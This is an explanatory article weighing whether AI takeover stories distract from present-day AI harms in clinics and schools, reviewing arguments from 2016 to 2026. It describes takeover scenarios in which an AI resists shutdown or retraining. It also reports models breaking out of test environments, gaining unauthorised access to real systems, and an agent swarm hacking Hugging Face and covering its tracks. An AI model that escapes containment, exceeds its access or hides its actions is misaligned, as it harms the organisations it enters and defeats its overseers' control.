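# Do AI takeover stories distract the public from present-day AI harms in healthcare and education?

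## What the claim says and how the dispute arose

The distraction claim is that fear of AI taking over the world reduces the attention or resources that go to harms AI already causes, in hospitals and schools among other places. Critics of the public debate over AI have made this argument for about a decade. Opponents reply that concern about one danger leaves concern about the other unchanged or even increases it. The dispute intensified in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

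In a takeover scenario, which researchers also call loss of control, AI systems escape human control and disempower or kill humanity. In a typical version, a company trains a system that is better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, and the system ends up with aims the company did not intend. Preventing people from switching it off or retraining it would serve almost any aim it had, and it has the skill to do so.

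Existential risk is a wider idea than AI takeover. The usual definition, which appears in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently or drastically curtail its potential". A takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would count. So would a plague that people designed with AI's help, even though no AI had escaped human control.

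A present-day harm is damage that AI systems already in use are doing to identifiable people or groups. For example, a clinic's prediction program might mark a patient in danger as safe to send home, or a student might have a chatbot write every essay and never learn to write one.

The distraction claim is that stories about AI takeover draw public attention away from present-day AI harms. This is a separate question from whether a takeover will ever happen, since takeover could be a real danger and still distract people from other real dangers, or a baseless fear that has no effect on their other worries. Most people who make the claim also think takeover is unlikely, so the two questions tend to get mixed together.

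### Three versions of the claim

People who say that takeover stories "distract" can mean quite different things.

The press version of the claim is that reporters and editors have limited space and airtime, so a story about extinction takes the place of one about a faulty hospital algorithm. The University of Washington's summary includes a complaint of this kind about both the reporters who invite predictions of disaster and the people who make them.

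The opinion version is about what ordinary people worry about. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), writes that "we" are so fixated on hypothetical superintelligent machines that we forget the harm AI is causing now. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across the board.)

The resources version of the claim is that takeover stories draw lawmaking, money and expertise away from present-day harms. A legislature might spend its session on runaway machines and pass no rules for medical chatbots, or a foundation might move a grant from work on present-day harms to work on takeover risk. Crawford and Calo made this version of the claim in 2016 when they complained that fears about the future were distracting researchers, since researchers' time is also a resource.

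The versions are connected because news coverage influences which issues the public considers important, an effect political scientists call agenda-setting, and politicians in turn watch the public. But one version can be true without the others. Suppose a newspaper drops a piece about chatbots in schools to make room for an extinction warning, and its readers become warier of AI in general, including school chatbots. The press version is then true and the opinion version false. If a foundation shifts its grants while coverage and opinion stay the same, only the resources version is true. Evidence for one version therefore doesn't establish the others, though people on both sides often write as if it did.

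All three are causal claims, so each needs a counterfactual estimate of how much attention present-day harms would have received if nobody had been talking about takeover. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in one month, 40 of them on present-day harms. The next month a takeover scare pushes the total to 200, with 60 on present-day harms. The share has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, which suggests distraction, but the number has risen by half, which suggests the opposite. The scare's actual effect depends on how many stories on present-day harms the paper would have run without it. If it would have run 50, the scare added ten. This is spillover, in which concern about one AI danger raises concern about another. If it would have run 80, because a hospital scandal broke that same month, the scare reduced the number by 20, which is crowding out.

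As AI becomes more capable and more widely used, it leads to both more takeover stories and more present-day harms to report. The two kinds of coverage could therefore grow together for years even if each slightly reduced the other. When a takeover story does displace another story, that story may have nothing to do with AI. Experimenters can avoid some of these problems when testing the version of the claim about public opinion, by showing takeover stories to a random half of a sample, but they can't run the same experiment on a parliament.

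### From 2016 to the summer of 2023

Warnings about AI takeover came before the complaint about them. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine far cleverer than its makers might escape their control. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball recalls with some irritation that the physicist Stephen Hawking regularly made similar predictions.

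Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made the complaint in October 2016, in a comment in the journal *Nature* titled *There is a blind spot in AI research*. The White House had just published a report on the future of AI, based on four workshops that Crawford and Calo had helped to organise. They thought the discussions had exposed a large gap. Hospitals and courtrooms were already using AI systems, they wrote, but there was no agreed method for assessing how those systems affected people over time. Meanwhile, hypothetical cases, such as a machine that destroys its makers or a driverless car that must choose whom to run over, had "dominated the public debate".

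Their main hospital example came from a 2015 study of a model that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia. The model did well in most situations, but it classed patients with asthma as fit to go home, even though asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely showed up in the training records as needing further care, and the model learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. To catch an error like that, someone has to study how the hospital works as well as how the software works. Crawford and Calo called this social-systems analysis and wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of it. The piece mentions schools once, in a closing line about the places AI was changing.

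The article makes a good case for studying AI in use but offers little evidence of distraction. Crawford and Calo gave no count of papers, grants or researchers to show that fear of superintelligence had reduced research on deployed systems, and the gap they described could have existed without Bostrom's writing.

For most readers the dispute began in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems. Elon Musk was among the signatories. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. He is now the best-known scientist to warn of extinction, but according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears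 about the field* (2023), he also raised a more immediate concern at the time, that AI could create convincing hoaxes.

Objections came quickly. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, told readers to "recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to turn to the problems of today. The extinction statement followed on 30 May, placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority in a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, among the signatories, along with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published within a day, asked why the signatories had picked out extinction when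 a pandemic was still going on and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat.

In June, *Nature*'s editors urged people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive, whereas serious discussion of actual risks, and action to contain them, were. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly quoted both passages to dispute them, and placed the editors among critics who wanted to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. The editors' conclusion also combines two versions of the claim, one about discussion of present risks and one about action to contain them.

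### The warnings of September 2026

Two announcements in the summer of 2026 led up to the current dispute. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards. These incidents are hard to place in the older debate between takeover risk and present-day harm, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is a small loss of control that also has an identifiable victim in the present, the organisation whose systems it enters.

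On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

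Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote two of them in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing advanced systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, also saw a meaningful risk, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it all as a "doom loop". By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150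 million views.

Coxon's argument was narrower than most of the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not accuse either of faking it. In his view, researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

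Sceptics suspected that the warnings were a sales tactic, since a product powerful enough to end the world would seem very valuable. Coxon replied, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. This answers the simplest version of the suspicion, that he was promoting his own Anthropic shares, although he still held equity in OpenAI. His post and his colleagues' replies show what people inside the companies believe, but not whether they are right. VandeHei and Allen, who took the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

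The distraction claim returned within two days. On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what people at the companies think, but argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. On 14 September Philip Ball (2026) made the distraction claim in the headline of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The same day the American magazine *The Nation* published the opposite view, David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), with a summary calling for fear and aggressive regulation. Marcetic's article followed on 24 September. On 1 October the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*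 (2026), called the extinction claims overblown and said that what was really happening was regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it.

### Who tends to stand where

The distraction claim comes mainly from researchers in AI ethics and law who study how AI affects people once it is in use, such as Crawford, Calo, Wachter and Gebru, and from journalists who draw on their work. Warnings of takeover come mostly from alignment researchers, some founders of the field such as Hinton and Bengio, and the heads of the companies building AI. Critics are suspicious of these warnings in large part because company heads are among those making them.

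Party politics is a poor guide to where people stand in this dispute. Marcetic remarks that views on the September warnings "don't break down along neat ideological lines". Even the left-wing press disagreed, with *Jacobin* calling the extinction debate largely beside the point ten days after *The Nation* told its readers to be afraid. Not everyone who dismisses takeover does so out of concern for patients and pupils, and the Pentagon official who made the "doom loop" remark was not arguing on their behalf.

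Many people hold both concerns. Marcetic is impatient with the debate, but he says outright that rogue systems and a future superintelligence are legitimate worries. The summary of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* combines the two concerns, saying that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not extinction is one of them. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) wrote in *TIME* that believing in such risks was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

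People like these show that one person can hold both concerns. The distraction claim could still be true, because it is about reporters, voters and grant-makers with limited time and money. An editor who sincerely cares about both extinction and faulty hospital software has limited space on the front page.

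## The case that takeover stories distract from present harms

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, gives the most complete account of how takeover stories could distract people. It responds to the extinction statement of May 2023. Three of the four authors are academics in Montreal, and the other, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. They think a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, though they don't rule it out, and they think most people who warn of it are sincere. They object that the warnings have side effects that the people issuing them haven't considered.

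### How attention would shift

The argument starts from the fact that governments, researchers and funders have limited time and money. Richards and colleagues compare takeover to an asteroid strike, which could also cause human extinction. Governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because one is unlikely and the money would come out of more pressing work, such as the move to clean energy.

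Scarcity matters mainly because people don't divide their attention sensibly. Richards and colleagues write that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public discussion clusters around one subject. For example, *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, Coxon's resignation spread within days from X to the *Wall Street Journal*, Fox News and the *Guardian*, and people who don't usually talk much about AI began asking whether it was going to kill everyone.

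Dramatic dangers have an advantage in attracting attention. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that media companies profit from talk of extinction because it sounds sensational, and that audiences tend to think pessimists intelligent and optimists naive. Extinction also outranks every hospital error if someone ranks dangers by multiplying the probability of each by the size of the harm and counts extinction as an infinite loss, because any probability above zero then gives an infinite result. Richards and colleagues liken this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. They don't think people set priorities this way, but they expect the severity of the imagined outcome to distort public understanding, research funding, company priorities and regulation.

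Critics also worry that a parliament can regulate AI without addressing present-day harms. Limiting the open release of AI models might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Researchers who must fill in questionnaires about extinction may give less thought to whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

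Richards and colleagues also claim that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but that work on known harms doesn't weaken protection against extinction. They argue that a rogue AI would have to pass visible checkpoints before it could kill everyone. It would need, for instance, an economy that runs without human labour, control of weapons of mass destruction, or the ability to manipulate people into helping it. Work against autonomous weapons or AI-driven scams today therefore also helps protect against extinction. The argument is weaker for medicine and education, since checking a hospital's triage software for bias wouldn't stop a rogue AI from getting any of these things.

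The scarcity argument also has a gap. Richards and colleagues expect talk of extinction to draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as well as from AI's other harms. The more widely that loss is spread, the less attention is lost from harms to patients and pupils. If AI takes up 5 per cent of a newspaper and extinction stories displace other stories at random, only one displaced story in 20 is about AI. The best reply is that extinction stories don't displace others at random. The reporter who covers Coxon's resignation is probably the one who would otherwise have looked into hospital software, and a parliamentary committee on technology probably faces the same trade-off.

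Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' and the public's attention to AI safety, although they worry that such an emotive subject may backfire. Merchant's experience gives slight support to the concession. Most of the people asking about extinction that week had not been following AI, so few of them can have been distracted from its effects in clinics.

### Why patients and pupils might lose out

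Richards and colleagues list surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and damage to workers among the neglected harms, but not harms in clinics or schools. A critic who extends their argument to these settings has to add that harms to patients and pupils are scattered and undramatic, which is often plausible. If a hospital had relied on the pneumonia model that Crawford and Calo described, each asthmatic patient wrongly sent home would have looked like any other patient whose pneumonia got worse. A pupil who has a chatbot write every essay is likewise harmed gradually rather than on any particular day.

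It also matters who the victims are. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI. Whittaker lists low-wage workers, disabled people and others whom AI systems already harm, and objects to waiting for a threat that also affects "the most privileged person in the entire world". On this view, waiting treats the people harmed earlier as if they didn't count.

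The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender connect the argument more directly to schools and medicine in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They include health care among the fields where AI already enables "routine discrimination", and point out that companies sell chatbots as a remedy for the shortage of schoolteachers and the lack of medical care for people on low incomes. The chatbots would then be used where there is no teacher or doctor to notice their mistakes.

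Hanna and Bender argue that sales pitches for AI and warnings of extinction rely on the same exaggeration of what it can do. They accuse AI companies of publishing unscientific reports that make their models seem intelligent. Salespeople can then offer the models as tutors and doctors, while people who fear takeover cite the same reports as evidence of danger, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios. If they are right, takeover stories would do harm even if attention were unlimited, because they would make a faulty product look more capable than it is.

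In early 2024, Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, with no understanding and no ability to reason. That comparison doesn't fit what happened in the summer of 2026, when, as Leigh Phillips recounts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. Hanna and Bender's point about clinics and schools holds up better, since a capable system can still be a poor substitute for a teacher.

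Exaggerated hopes for AI, like exaggerated fears, can distract people from its present harms. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* says that excitement about what AI might do has made people lose sight of what it is already doing. If takeover stories disappeared, some of the attention might go to promises of miracle cures, which would not help a patient whom a hospital's software had misjudged.

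Harms to pupils do sometimes get public attention. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, cites classroom AI bans as a sign of growing agreement across party lines. That agreement was forming before Coxon resigned.

### Who gets to speak

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors complained about doomsday talk in a passage that the AI Now Institute reprinted. One of their two reasons was that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it. They argued that this competition encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry, and that an arms race in military AI is already raising the risk of a catastrophic war.

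The other reason was that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate discussion of AI's risks. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". On this view, takeover stories displace people as well as topics. For example, if four of the five witnesses at a hearing on AI build AI models, there isn't room for both a nurse and a teacher to testify.

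The editors proposed inviting researchers who study AI's harms, and representatives of the communities at risk, to events such as the summit Britain was then planning. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editors had dismissed the danger "pretty summarily, without engagement", and Price and Connelly's reply followed in July. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't weaken the editors' proposal, because people at a summit can take the risk of extinction seriously and also listen to nurses.

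The guest lists at two AI events in September 2026 look much as the editors feared. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September. Six days earlier, industry leaders including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks. It is hard to say how much takeover stories contributed, since a president who wanted company signatures would have invited company heads anyway.

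Ball sees the same deference in the press. He writes that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best and hardly asked where their claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

### Marcetic, Mollick and Gebru

Three critics who made the distraction claim in the autumn of 2026 agree on little else.

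Branko Marcetic takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, but he argues in Jacobin that people are forgetting the danger from present-day AI. His main example is a near-disaster in the spring of 2026. An American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely said the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials discovered the mistake. A war between the two countries could become nuclear, so Marcetic thinks the errors of present-day AI can threaten human survival too.

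He considers it a more insidious harm that students hand their thinking over to chatbots. According to a caption to the article, inflated claims have encouraged the use of AI in health care before it is ready and have made inexperienced users more likely to accept its mistakes.

Judging by Marcetic's own sources, present harms seem to have been less completely forgotten than he suggests. He cites a CNN report of 18 September for the ship, and a *New York Times* article of 15 September and a *Washington Post* article of 22 September for the damage to students. All three appeared in the weeks when he says everyone was fixated on extinction. There might have been more such articles without the scare, but major newsrooms were plainly still publishing them.

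Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a milder version of this argument in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He says people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but he has a thousand other worries about things that are already going to happen, starting with AI's effect on jobs. He thinks that if the panic settles on the idea that AI will kill everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

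Mollick is also afraid of losing AI's benefits. He says AI is damaging schools but could also become a universal tutor, and it might improve health care. Whether it does depends on choices people are making now, and a public that talks only about extinction will leave those choices to others. The interview illustrates his complaint, since the first question was about extinction even though he was there to discuss a new field guide to AI.

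Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, makes the harshest version of this argument because she thinks the companies are distracting the public on purpose. She told Democracy Now! that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", while lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". She called this a ploy. If she is right, more balanced reporting would only partly solve the problem, because the companies would keep looking for ways to avoid the courts.

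### What the companies gain

Gebru's accusation is part of a broader argument about the industry's interests, which is separate from the argument about attention. Extinction warnings could increase a company's profits or make people care less about hospitals, and either could happen without the other.

The simplest benefit AI companies get from takeover stories is advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrows the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A researcher who says AI could kill everyone is also telling investors that nothing else they could fund is as important. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. When Serazio wrote this in October,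 OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public.

Serazio, a professor of communication, has also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they promise efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. AI companies therefore seem to prefer a cheerful message when they advertise to ordinary customers. Fear of extinction is more likely to impress investors and governments. Bristow and colleagues add potential recruits to that list, since they may want to work on something that sounds so important.

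The legal gain that companies get from takeover stories matters more to patients and pupils. When hospital software injures someone, a court can ask who built it, who bought it and who checked it. Stories about machines escaping human control make the companies that built them look like bystanders. Merchant instead describes the summer's break-ins as felony hacks that the companies allowed their systems to carry out. Editors at the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) made the same point in the headline of their 2026 interview with Gebru, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, urging readers not to let runaway models become the companies' excuse.

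Companies may also be able to steer regulation away from their ordinary products. Bristow and colleagues argue that a company looks responsible when it calls for rules to prevent human extinction, but such rules may leave out any technology that isn't powerful enough to threaten humanity. They would then not cover a hospital's triage software or a school's chatbot.

Lennard writes that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to leave known harms alone. She finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Another explanation for the timing is that the companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The warnings also began with a junior researcher's resignation, and the executives joined in afterwards.

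### Replies to the argument from interest

Many of the people giving the warnings have left the AI companies or oppose them, which makes it hard to see the warnings as only advertising. Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic, and Merchant reports that two more AI employees quit that same week. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, run a research institute that doesn't sell a chatbot. The bill Phillips describes would also be a strange result of advertising. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States has strict safety rules.

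Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio likewise thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". The resignations are therefore evidence against deliberate deceit, but not against the argument that the warnings work as advertising. That argument needs evidence that warnings bring in money or customers, and the evidence so far is mixed. Serazio notes that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the open letter of March 2023, but chatbots were improving and spreading over the same period. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

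Some critics argue that the companies can't really believe the warnings, because they carry on building AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that if industry leaders thought their systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. But they may carry on for the reason Coxon gave, that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Seymour himself describes this reasoning, with some scorn, as a belief that the conscientious must build AI before "the evil ones" do. The reasoning may be self-serving, but it is consistent with believing the warnings. Lennard reports that by mid-September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk were also publicly urging a slowdown.

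People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can have commercial interests too. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, and the *Noema* essay warns against regulating AI as strictly as nuclear weapons. A company that sells AI to hospitals might welcome experts calling extinction far-fetched. That is no reason to reject the essay, and by the same standard Altman's interests don't refute a warning of extinction.

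Above all, a company's motive to distract the public doesn't show that the public is distracted. The company might fail, or make things worse for itself. Merchant has accused the industry of "doom marketing" and is sure that AI won't exterminate humanity, yet thinks the fear of extinction may help the movement against big technology companies. The editors of Current Affairs have already used the warnings this way, asking why private companies should have such power over the human future. If Merchant is right, this fear could win allies for people who campaign about AI in hospitals and schools.

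### What each version predicts

Bristow and colleagues recommend testing whether the two camps compete for money and attention, which would narrow the dispute. Different versions of the distraction claim imply different results. Lennard's version is difficult to test because extinction talk could be convenient for AI companies whether or not anyone's attention shifted.

| Version | What should follow a surge of takeover stories | What would count against it |
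|---|---|---|
| Finite attention | AI reporters, technology committees and AI funders do less on present-day harms than they otherwise would have | These specialists keep up their work, and takeover draws in new people and money |
| Exclusion (*Nature*'s editors) | Executives and technologists get a larger share of quotations and invitations, and people who study or suffer present-day harms get a smaller one | The shares stay the same, or more patients, nurses and teachers get a hearing |
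| Forgetting (Marcetic) | People who read takeover stories worry less about present-day harms than similar people who don't | Their worry about present-day harms stays level or rises |
| Lost choices (Mollick) | People discuss less how schools, clinics and employers should use AI, including its benefits | Practical discussion continues at the same rate |
| Escape from liability (Gebru) | Voluntary standards replace binding rules, and fewer companies face lawsuits under existing law | Legislators pass binding rules on present-day harms, and lawsuits continue |
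| Advertising (Seymour and Serazio) | Investors put more money into AI, and hospitals and schools buy more of it | Investors pull back, or hospitals and schools restrict AI |

Marcetic's prediction is the easiest to check, because researchers can test it in an experiment on readers. Gebru's will take years to check, because lawsuits are slow and companies that want to avoid liability have reason to lobby whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

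## The case that the two concerns do not compete

Critics mostly make the distraction argument in columns and interviews, where they don't have to set out every step. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and five colleagues (2025) set out the steps so that they could test each one. Most of the seven are philosophers at European universities. They drew on sources including *Nature*'s editorial, Gebru's remarks and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and they don't suggest that any one critic holds the whole argument.

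Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. Together, the premises imply that it does distract from them, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

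### Testing the premises

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction attracted the money. They think ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people more worried about extinction. This is their most convincing answer, and it applies equally to the investment that Serazio noticed. Their suggestion that new investment could also support work on present harms is less convincing, because people who invest in a chatbot company want a product to sell, and few of them pay anyone to check a hospital's software.

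AI executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, so wealth and power probably explain AI executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does. But the comparison also helps the critics, because tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. AI executives who play up the dangers are doing something unusual that needs explaining.

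There is less evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. They infer that OpenAI wanted to suppress discussion of every kind of harm. That doesn't follow, because a company can silence its staff about particular faults while its chief executive talks freely about extinction. They argue more convincingly that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation.

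In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that present harms still get politicians' attention, but the legislature had already spent time on the vetoed bill.

They reject the second premise because one cause can gain attention and resources without another losing them. They argue that extinction is such a broad danger that people who think about it end up considering many other risks too. As evidence, they cite a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that funders were still supporting organisations in the field.

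Swoboda and colleagues rely on this review as evidence of spillover and for their conclusion that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though Grunewald considered none of its strands of evidence conclusive alone. Their other examples come from 2023 and 2024, long before Coxon's resignation. They also concede that talk of extinction could cause "some" distraction, even if it isn't significant. For instance, a funder worried about bias might pay to clean up the data that AI systems learn from, while a funder worried about takeover might think that a waste of money.

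A bigger problem is that Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction gives only a few sentences, under the second premise, to Richards and colleagues' argument that attention is scarce. The four effects are mainly about companies and politicians, so a critic could give up all four and keep the scarcity argument.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The institute has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the weaknesses above do not depend on who wrote it.

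### Why one worry may add to another

The spillover argument is that a new reason to distrust a technology, including AI, rarely makes its other faults look smaller and often makes people look for more of them. A driver who learns that a carmaker hid a brake fault, for example, doesn't usually worry less about the airbags. Futrelle compares the AI news of summer 2026 to spotting a cockroach at home, which usually means there are many more out of sight. A parent who accepts the comparison might well start asking about the chatbot at their child's school.

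The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, makes a more general argument. He thinks people should presume that one concern does not distract from another, because those who claim it does usually want somebody to drop a cause. He argues that telling people about a new danger from AI won't normally make them less afraid of the old ones, and may well make them more afraid. He was discussing survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that headlines about extinction did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

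Mowshowitz allows for exceptions. Anyone with a fixed budget for reducing harm has to choose how to divide it. In politics, someone who lists five dangers may also find that opponents attack the weakest and ignore the other four. That could hurt people who campaign about AI in hospitals, even if the public has enough attention for both takeover and hospital harms. If campaigners mention extinction alongside a triage program that misjudges patients, a hostile minister can mock the talk of extinction and never address the triage program.

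Whether worry about takeover spreads to present-day harms probably also depends on the story. A story about a company losing track of its own system gives readers a reason to distrust the company, but one about a machine that outwits everyone may instead persuade them that AI is brilliant, as Hanna and Bender fear. Even people who worry about both problems may not have time to act on both. A parent worried about takeover and school chatbots, for example, may have only one free evening to write to a politician.

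### Narayanan's change of mind

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used to make the distraction argument but has given it up. In May 2023 he wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, he praised the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction. By then he had held his new view for more than a year and had already explained it in talks and on podcasts.

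Narayanan argues that distraction might happen in individual opinion, which the experiments tested, or among the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy. People might keep worrying about biased software while the groups that lobby against it lose influence to groups that lobby about extinction. Narayanan thinks this hasn't happened either. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

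His admission deserves some weight because people are usually reluctant to say publicly that they were wrong, and he hasn't joined those who warn of takeover. But his view on coalitions was an impression drawn from several political episodes, and he hadn't counted grants or laws.

Narayanan's work is a small example of attention shifting the other way. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor used to write mainly about AI's present-day and near-term effects in a project called AI Snake Oil. Then they published an essay on AI's longer-term future, and it became the most influential thing either had done. They decided to spend more time on that subject and renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They wanted to offer sober analysis of a topic that attracts speculation, and they might have changed focus anyway. Still, readers' interest in AI's future led two experts on its present-day effects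 to spend less time on those effects.

### The opposite complaint

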